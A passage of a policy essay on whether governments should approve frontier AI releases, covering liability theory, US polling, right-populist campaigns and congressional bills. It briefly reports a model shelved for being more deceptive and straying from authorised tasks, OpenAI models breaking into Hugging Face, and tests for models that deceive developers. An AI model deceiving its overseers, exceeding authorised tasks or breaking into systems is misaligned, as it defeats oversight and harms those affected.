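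A large enough fine could in principle deter a company from risking irreversible harm, such as deaths. But if deterrence fails, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the model after the first accident. By contrast, when an ordinary product causes its first injuries, the manufacturer can recall it and courts can work out what went wrong before many more people get hurt.

Shavell's argument may apply even to the largest frontier developers, which are worth much more than the $50 billion in the example. On paper, some could pay $500 billion. If they could pay that much in practice, their incentives would be closer to what society wants, and the argument would apply mainly to smaller developers. But a company's market value is mostly a guess about its future profits, not cash it holds. Nvidia, the chipmaker, lost about $1 trillion in value within days of its chief executive's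 resignation in November, according to Lau and colleagues. A developer whose model had just caused a national disaster would probably lose value at least as fast, and its victims would have to share what remained with its lenders and suppliers.

The premise about care is too strict. Companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputations, the consciences of their staff and fear of what legislators might do. These reduce the gap Shavell identified, though nobody can calculate by how much.

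The point about knowledge is more awkward for supporters of government review. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them. A regulator who knows less than the company will sometimes block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. Review can narrow the gap in knowledge because the company has to show officials the model and its test results, but it works only if the tests find the dangers that matter.

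Shavell's reasoning also doesn't establish that governments need the power to approve releases. It supports some requirement before harm occurs, which could be a safety standard, a compulsory test or compulsory insurance. An insurer facing a $500 billion claim would want to inspect the model, and might well refuse to cover it. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that combining liability with regulation can be best, with a regulatory standard less strict than it would be without lawsuits. The prevention argument therefore favours keeping AI companies liable after they pass a review. It favours the power to stop a release most clearly when the release can't be undone, as with open weights.

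### Ignorant voters and bad officials

Few voters could explain how a frontier model works, and they know it. When the polling firm Verasight asked Americans in June 2026 whether they trusted the government or the company more to judge the safety of a disputed Anthropic model, 56 percent did not feel familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that such ignorance is a reason to give better-informed people more political power.

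Voters can control AI review as they control drug testing and aircraft inspection, without judging each case themselves. They elect politicians, who set limits and hire experts to apply them, and then judge whether the results are tolerable. Himmelreich has doubts about public participation, but he recommends something close to this, which is better democratic control of the agencies that govern AI rather than wider participation. This works only if voters can see what the agencies do. Americans had very little to judge, because the threshold was classified and the framework was unpublished.

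The worry about bad officials is better founded. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complained that the government had cut off Fable 5 while showing almost none of its evidence, and that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. That is a fair description of the June order, but a better process, with written reasons and an independent judge, could meet the objection. Leaving the decision to Anthropic would not have provided a neutral judge either.

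Officials may also serve the industry they are supposed to watch. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says Trump scaled back his executive order on AI after giving in to industry pressure. Hatheway made a similar complaint in May about the White House's plan to have company executives help design the review, and noted that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In November, Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate their chief executive, Jensen Huang, and they did. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that agents at the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the Justice Department took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

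If a captured regulator approves every model, the public is roughly where it is now, with companies deciding for themselves, although official approval might make people less cautious. It would be worse if the regulator blocked a company's rivals or punished a firm that had offended the president. No company can block a competitor's release by itself. Capture is therefore more a reason to limit approval power with published standards and court appeals than a reason to prefer the companies' judgment.

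### People without a vote

American voters are only some of the people an American model might harm. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, then almost everyone in the world should have a say in almost everything.

An elected government answers only to its own voters, but its decisions about AI models can affect people abroad. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, users in London and Toronto lost the model because of an official they had no part in choosing. This does not favour companies, whose boards represent even fewer people, but it does limit what the argument about authority can prove. If authority depends on consent, Britain and Canada should decide what risks their own people run, and American approval should not be the only approval that counts.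 The reported White House request in September that companies keep new models from British testers would also be hard to defend.

National review does least about open weights and cyberattacks, which cross borders easily. Governments would have to cooperate on those, and American opinion on cooperation depends on how pollsters ask. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults. It found that 77 percent, including 82 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans, wanted an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV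 warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). Many Republicans seem to like a treaty in the abstract, but less so when the alternative is for the country to act independently.

### Companies that hold back unasked

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

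OpenAI gave up a release because of the results of its own tests, at some cost to its business, although no American law required it to. Anthropic had also kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. Both decisions count against the simplest version of the prevention argument, in which a company does only what the threat of a lawsuit makes it do.

It is unclear how much companies' decisions to hold back models should reassure the public. Outsiders hear about these decisions because restraint makes a good story, but they don't know which released models a stricter judge would have stopped. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own standards, which OpenAI can change. Competition also discourages restraint. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company can slow only its own work, so a careful developer may just lose its place to a careless one.

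In Pettit's account of freedom, a slave with a kind master may suffer no interference for years but still depends on the master's mood. The public's position is much less dire, but in September it similarly depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Hatheway drew the same lesson from Anthropic's decision about Mythos, writing that a safety regime that depends on which CEO is in charge "is not a safety regime." Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, seems to agree. In June, he proposed compulsory third-party testing, with governments able to block high-risk deployments, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

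### What Americans tell pollsters

If elected governments should decide because they answer to the public, then public opinion matters, and most Americans want more caution. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

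People also say they would accept slower progress. In a nationally representative Gallup poll in 2025, 80 percent of respondents (88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans) preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation. In the same poll, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports. The results do not show whether people would choose safety or the lead over China if the two conflicted.

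The November midterms showed that AI can affect votes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In that poll, by NBC News, 23 percent chose "crucial" and 33 percent "major". The figure is weak evidence about frontier models, because a voter could call the issue crucial without having any view on whether the government should test a model. The question combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills, and 76 percent of the same voters would oppose a new data center in their community. Nazzaro and Frazin add in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher among their concerns.

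Other pollsters asked about review directly. On May 7, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life, and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans about the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82 percent were in favour and 4 percent against. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger rules for AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11 and published every question in its *AI Toplines* (2026). Verasight polled 1,690 adults in the second half of June, shortly after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and gives the results by party in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

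| Poll | What respondents supported or preferred | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | The White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% | 79% (Harris voters) | 90% (Trump voters) |
| AI Policy Institute | Government experts testing models before release, in cooperation with companies | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review, over voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
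| AI Policy Institute | A bill making companies run safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Verasight | Compulsory review by independent third parties | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Verasight | Federal authority to block a system "found to pose a risk" | 81% | 83% | 80% |
| Verasight | Government having the final say in safety disputes with companies | 49% | 53% | 52% |

Support crosses party lines in every row, but its size depends a good deal on the wording. The Institute for Family Studies credited the idea to the White House, which may be why Trump voters liked it more than Harris voters did. The AI Policy Institute found 59 percent in favor of testing by government experts and 23 percent against after presenting arguments on both sides, including that it could give officials too much influence over private companies and slow American AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*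 (2026) reports this as the low end of a range that runs up to 78 percent across eight questions about oversight.

Most of these questions do not measure support for giving the government power to approve or block a release. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, "required review" meant that companies would have to submit their most advanced models to the government before release, but the poll did not specify what would happen to a model that did badly. Some respondents surely assumed that the company could not release it. Others may have imagined a report or a warning label. A person can want officials to test every frontier model and still want the company to make the final decision. There is a hint of this view in the answers. The bill that would make companies run the tests themselves did 12 points better than testing by government experts, though respondents had heard the worry about too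 much government control in both cases.

A February survey by the Program for Public Consultation came closer to asking about approval. It found that 78 percent of adults, including 82 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans, wanted new AI programs to "first pass" a government-designed test. But the question concerned programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, and not general-purpose models that might help a hacker.

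Verasight's question about blocking a release is the most direct evidence, and support for blocking was very high. But Verasight presented no opposing argument and asked only about a system already "found to pose a risk". Establishing that risk is the difficult part, and Verasight did not specify how large it must be, who would find it, or what would happen if the finding were wrong. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and AI companies, support for the government fell to 49 percent, while about 16 percent chose the companies and 35 percent were not sure. Fox News had found similar doubts in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, who wanted AI development to go slowly but were unsure who should steer it.

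So the polls show real public support for letting the government stop a dangerous model, and almost none for letting companies make the final decision. They are much less clear about how easily officials should be able to use that power, or whether a model should need an agency's approval before release.

People can also support government authority without having confidence in those who hold it now. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that CAISI exists only by executive action, so a future administration could weaken or abolish it, and asked whether Congress should establish it by law. Sixty-four percent said yes, including 67 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans.

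## The populist and right-leaning case against leaving it to large technology firms

On Friday, May 15, 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump sent him a letter about frontier AI. They asked for an executive order that would require "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before companies deploy them. The best-known signer was Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House and now the host of the *War Room* podcast. In Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, Bannon said the letter went further than his earlier warnings because it demanded approval as well as testing. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's political movement.)

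Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, organised the letter. Its chair, Amy Kremer, led some of the first Tea Party protests against big government in 2009 and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organiser, signed as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. About three dozen signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

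The signers' main argument was a comparison with nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and aircraft, which it certifies. They wanted the same care for AI systems that can, or soon will, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). They thought the companies could not police themselves, and that no private corporation should have "unilateral authority" to deploy technology with such consequences for national security (Gizmodo, *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*). They also complained that some firms had talked openly about selling their best systems to countries with different values (The Decoder, *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*).

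The two comparisons support different powers. Aircraft certification is close to what the letter requested, since an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until the regulator approves the design. Nuclear controls begin earlier, with possession, because enriched uranium is dangerous even in storage. Similar controls on AI would cover training and internal use, and might have applied to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Neither comparison works well for open weights, because people can copy them over the internet and a regulator can't then withdraw them the way it can ground a fleet of airliners.

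Trump's order of June 2 left testing voluntary, so the letter's signers did not get their main demand. They had quite different complaints about AI, and only some of those complaints are reasons to review models before release.

### Bannon on public and private power

Bannon's main complaint is about who governs. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he told a meeting in Washington in September (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). On this view, a country that has to rely on a company's good judgment about a weapon-like technology has given up part of its sovereignty. This nationalist version of the argument about authority leads quite directly to giving the government power to approve releases, because a government that can only advise still depends on the company.

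Steve Bannon doesn't want to stop American AI development. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he called for immediate executive action while Congress works on legislation, and eventually a regulator that might resemble the Atomic Energy Commission, which once ran the American nuclear programme. He also distrusts the AI executives who ask for rules. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, he warned that regulation could give the largest labs a "moat" against competitors and let them shift financial risk onto the public.

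That worry is fair, but it also applies to his own proposal. A company with thousands of employees can afford months of testing and a staff of lawyers much more easily than a new firm can. Congress could reduce the problem by reviewing only the most capable models, but then the firms that build them would be the ones dealing with the regulator every few weeks.

Bannon rejects the objection that review would let China catch up. He says Washington should first cut China off from American chips and technology, and could then take its time over regulation. This only works if Chinese developers can't make much progress without American help, and he offers little evidence for that. He would also expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies, which would slow those companies down. Of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American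 institutions years later, according to a Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR.

Humans First has since moved in the same direction. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

### Workers and data centers

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has made the most sustained populist argument about AI and jobs. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he warned that machines could push aside truckers, cashiers and young professionals while "tech barons" gained more wealth and influence than anyone before them. UnHerd (2025) reports that he expected "a new kind of caste system". In June 2026 he told the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, that "mega corporations" had lost their moral compass, according to Axios' *Republican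 Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). He was also promoting a bill, which the House had just passed, to stop employers from dragging out union contract negotiations.

Hawley gives jobs as one reason for his bill to make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department before deployment. This is a weak reason, because a model could pass every test for hacking and bioweapons and still do a cashier's job, and the more reliable it is, the more cashiers it will replace. The damage to jobs depends on what thousands of employers do after the release. An agency could refuse to approve a model because it would put too many people out of work, but it would then run much of the economy's technology policy, and the May letter asked for nothing like that. Concern for workers is a better argument for stronger unions than for review before release. It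 also better supports another of Hawley's bills, which would make companies report AI's effects on their workforces.

Data centers are even further from model review, because a data center needs the same electricity whether its models are dangerous or harmless. Hawley's 2026 op-ed in The Free Press, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, opens in Festus, Missouri, where hundreds of residents had packed a high school gymnasium for a council meeting. The council approved a $6 billion data center, and voters then removed every incumbent who had supported it. Hawley wants binding rules on data centers' power supply, water use and effect on household electricity rates, according to Morning Answer Chicago's *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*.

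Kremer also took up the issue, with a national day of protest in July and plans for a bus tour in September. At one of the July protests, in New Jersey, a Transformer reporter met Democrats, Republicans and people with no party, according to *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Few of them knew much about Humans First except its name. They had come to stop a building from going up, so their attendance doesn't show that they support federal approval of AI models.

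### Children, family and faith

Kremer says she joined the cause because of stories about chatbots manipulating children or helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that her agenda was family-first and fitted easily with Trump's positions.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who also signed the letter, objects more broadly to the government's usual reasons for speeding up AI, which are to beat China and grow the economy. At the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, he said these amounted to a message of "a barren life", in which parents must be ready to give up everything, including a happier future for their children. The May poll on the White House's plan to vet AI systems also came from his institute.

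Chatbots do harm children, but a review of frontier models would catch little of that harm. It often develops over months of conversation, and a cheap older model can cause it as easily as a new one. Lawsuits also work better for this kind of harm than for a cyberattack, because the family usually knows which chatbot the child used, the company may have the transcripts, and a large developer can pay the damages. Hawley's main remedies for children reflect this. He and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products so that parents could sue the companies, and his GUARD Act is meant to shield children from chatbots.

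Religious critics are often more worried about what AI's builders believe than about any particular model. Joe Allen, a former editor at *War Room* who helped conceive Humans First, has written and spoken for years against transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond the natural limits of human life. He told Transformer that this belief should especially trouble Christians because it treats human invention as able to supersede God's creation. Josh Hawley made a related argument in his 2025 speech, claiming that transhumanists want to overcome everything common in human life, "which means replacing common people" (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*). In June 2026, he told a gala that AI would test the nation's "great moral covenant" (Josh Hawley's Senate office, 2026, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*).

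Concern for human dignity probably explains why so many pastors signed a letter about cybersecurity and financial systems, but it is hard to turn into a test. Examiners can measure whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, but they have no comparable way to measure whether it offends human dignity. Someone who objects to replacing people at all should want limits on what companies may build or use AI for, and might consider an approved model just as bad as an unapproved one.

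### The memory of censorship

Many conservatives distrust AI companies because of what social media companies did around 2020. In an April 2026 op-ed for The Washington Times, Kremer wrote that the billionaires who had censored conservatives, silenced Trump after the 2020 election and removed people who questioned the official account of COVID-19 now wanted to be trusted as stewards of MAGA. She added that the industry argues against regulation by saying it would help China, while also arguing for the right to sell chips to China. By 2025, AI had become the main target in debates about technology at the National Conservatism Conference. Debates at earlier conferences had dealt with censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025).

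This has some force as an argument against trusting companies, because people who think a company used its control over a platform for political ends have reason to expect the same from a company that controls a chatbot. But it is an awkward argument for federal approval, because an agency that can delay a model's release can also pressure the developer to change the model's answers. The White House recognized this danger in March 2026, when it asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress if agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate what information they provide.

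The May letter makes the problem a little worse, because it lists "election integrity" among the risks of frontier AI. A federal official who could delay a model on that ground would have much the same influence over political speech that Kremer resented Facebook having. A law could avoid most of this problem by letting officials refuse release only over dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

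### Who started Humans First

Some of the letter's fiercest critics were conservatives who thought Humans First was a front. The group grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that researches AI risks and lobbies for policies to reduce them. Two people from the center incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money to start. It launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing branch, and in April it became purely conservative, with Kremer in charge. The center had received more than $10.5 million by early 2024 from a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same foundation. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation, which has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

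Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, called the group a front built to launder a progressive agenda through conservative voices. He is a policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, which is on the other side of the fight over AI regulation. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) added that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had helped organise one of the July protests. Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know him. But she told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the center's loan, and would not say how large it was.

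The critics are right about where the group came from, but they have not shown that the letter's signers are insincere. Bannon had been warning his audience about AI for more than a year before the letter. The source of a loan is also irrelevant to whether companies should approve their own models. However, the group's origins do make the letter poor evidence of a spontaneous revolt among Trump's supporters. The polls, in which most Republicans favour government testing, are much better evidence of what those supporters think.

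### The case against the populists on the right

Most of Trump's advisers took the other side. Axios reported that when the letter arrived, the prevailing view in the White House was that light regulation would win America the AI race, and even officials who liked testing had backed away from requiring approval. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) had advised Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Asked in September whether he shared researchers' fears about AI, Trump said he had none and was concerned about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind (Gil, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction*). He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a "smart president", referring to himself.

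Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI* names David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who had persuaded Trump to hold back. Opponents of regulation tell him that the existential risks are exaggerated, that existing rules are enough, and that hasty new ones could cut short the AI boom, help cause a crash and leave the country behind China. They also doubt that the government could pay for the talent it would need. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, are on the other side. Bessent worries about what errant models could do to the financial system.

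Libertarians object to giving the government this power at all. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argued that Hawley's review bill would drain time and money that companies could spend staying ahead, and that he had exaggerated the threat to jobs. It also warned about the bill's mention of "potential nationalization" among the measures officials might recommend. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The libertarians' best argument is that the agency's reach could spread, because an office that Congress asks to look at weapons, civil liberties, competition and the labour market could find a reason to object to almost any model. A narrower bill would answer much of this objection but drop some of what Hawley's supporters care about most.

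Other conservatives take a middle position. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praised the June order because national security agencies could test the strongest models "in a voluntary and timely manner" (Mahmood, 2026, *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also supported the order. He wanted federal testers to consider the risk that AI could improve itself without human help, and saw the order as a blueprint for dealing with dangers other than hacking, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Banks and Bannon might well agree on what testers should look for, but they differ on whether the company can ignore the result.

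### The fight over state laws

The same factions had already fought over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a weaker version and then abandoned it, arguing that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed national ones. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

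Republican leaders tried again late in the year through the annual defence bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The America First Policy Institute applauded the order, objecting especially to state laws that, in its view, force AI systems to produce ideological results (Mahmood, 2025, *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*).

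An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress. In its March 2026 framework, it asked for a national law that would override "cumbersome" state rules, according to KPMG's summary. This alarmed people who already distrusted the industry, because the advice against a new federal regulator meant Congress would remove the states' rules without putting a new regulator in their place. The framework did include proposals on children and communities, the subjects on which the White House was most likely to lose its own voters.

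The industry's political spending intensified the dispute. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has tried to weaken state regulation. Kremer accused the industry of promising to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to punish candidates who support any guardrails, and named Hawley and Blackburn as two of the few politicians willing to stand up to it.

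There is a good argument for a single national rule on frontier models, because a hosted model released in California is available in Texas the same day, and fifty separate approvals would be absurd. But this supports replacing state laws with a federal one, and a voluntary framework replaces very little. States also make rules about chatbots for children and where data centers can go, which a federal review of dangerous capabilities would not cover. So a conservative can consistently support federal approval of frontier models and still want the states to keep most of their other powers over AI.

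The politics will change in January, when Democrats take over Congress. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects them to try to pass AI guardrails, possibly with help from sceptical Republicans, and expects Trump to resist.

### Allies with other reasons

At the September meeting in Washington, Bannon spoke after Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont, and both attacked the power of technology companies. But Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, and he planned a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Bannon wanted American development to continue under regulation, with the whole industry under "quarantine" from the Chinese Communist Party.

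The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the meeting. It was also behind the "Pro-Human AI Declaration", in which faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations agreed on a set of principles. One heading is "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions", according to Attack of the Fanboy. The heading is broad enough to cover both the regulator Bannon proposes and the ban Sanders proposes.

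AI safety groups mostly want review because they fear a catastrophe, including one in which people lose control of an AI system. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the June order but thought voluntary frameworks were "not enough" (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*). In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, had asked the White House to work with Congress on a lasting enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties (ARI, 2026, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*). Allen, by contrast, was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin. He thought the warnings were exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on.

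Progressive critics tend to start with how institutions use AI on people with little power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to policing and immigration. It wants workers, teachers, parents and affected communities to drive decisions about AI, including decisions never to use some systems. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that Trump's supposedly voluntary framework had become licensing in practice, contradicting the June order.

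These groups could all support the same bill and then disagree about the first model an agency refused. A safety researcher would want to stop a model that hides its intentions, even if it were useless to a hacker. Sanders might want to stop work on superintelligence altogether, but Bannon would oppose that if China continued. They agree on fairly little, mostly the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control. A law limited to those dangers would have the best chance of holding the coalition together, and would leave disputes over jobs, chatbots and data centers to other laws.

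### Asking an agency they distrust

Kremer became known through a movement against big government, and Bannon has spent years attacking the federal bureaucracy. Both now want federal officials to decide which AI models Americans may use.

They answer that somebody will have this power anyway, and that voters can at least replace a government. Kremer's version relies on popular pressure. She told Transformer that the industry had "built a moat around the White House", but that the president could be moved and the companies could not buy off the people. A conservative can also reasonably distrust officials who judge opinions while accepting those who inspect reactors. Most of the dangers in the May letter are closer to reactor safety than to matters of opinion, which removes much of the apparent contradiction.

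The signers asked for an executive order, so the power they wanted would have gone first to Trump and then to his successors. A future Democratic president could keep the order, appoint new officials and add misinformation to the list of dangers. The June restrictions on Anthropic showed how quickly officials could act against a single firm.

Bannon's plan to start with executive action and legislate later is better, provided the legislation comes. His model for the eventual regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, is less promising because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought it could not do both. An AI agency that also had to help American firms beat China would have the same conflict, and people who fear the influence of technology companies should be among the first to object.

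Hawley relies more on Congress. When he introduced his bill in 2025, he said testing would better inform "Congress and the American people" about the risks (Josh Hawley's Senate office, 2025, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*). In 2026 he told Raw Story that the bill was "pretty modest" and mainly a way to track national security risks (Raw Story, 2026, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). People who distrust agencies should prefer a law like this to an executive order, because officials cannot rewrite a law on their own.

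## What the bills before Congress would let the government do

In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and anything else the programme needs. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The text is closer to Hawley's description of the bill as "pretty modest" than to Dean Ball's description of it as a veto point.

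The department would examine how likely the model was to help a foreign adversary, threaten critical infrastructure or deceive its own developers. It would then send the developer a formal report. The bill does not set a standard that a model must meet before release, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model immediately after receiving a report that described the model as a serious danger.

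The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test. It forbids deployment only by companies that aren't participating, so a company could probably release a model while officials were still testing it. But the bill doesn't define "participate". An energy secretary who wanted more power could decide that releasing a model mid-test counts as not participating, and the test could then delay the release for months. That reading would lend some support to Ball's warning, but Congress could rule it out by adding one sentence to the bill.

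Two of the definitions are broad. "Deployment" includes an open-source release, so a company that publishes a model's weights has the same duties as one that sells access. "Developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a covered model for commercial use. If a large company published such a model, a five-person start-up that retrained it for a product would also have to join the programme and would face the same minimum fine for violations.

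S. 2938 is a bill for gathering evidence about whether the government should have approval power. Its programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing.

### Thirty days with the NSA

On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10.

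Their bill would make something like the order's framework compulsory. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range than the order's secret hacking benchmark covers.

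The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, and could take 30 more. It could extend a review only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The company would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

Of the bills introduced, this one comes closest to the approval that Bannon and his co-signers asked for in May, because a company would have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The deadline is good because it would prevent the NSA from blocking a model by ignoring it. The standard is less satisfactory, since it seems to be whatever the NSA recommends. An agency running out of time might also send a long list of demands on day 59 to avoid losing its say.

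Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this job. The main rival bill in the House relies on them.

### Emergency orders instead of approval

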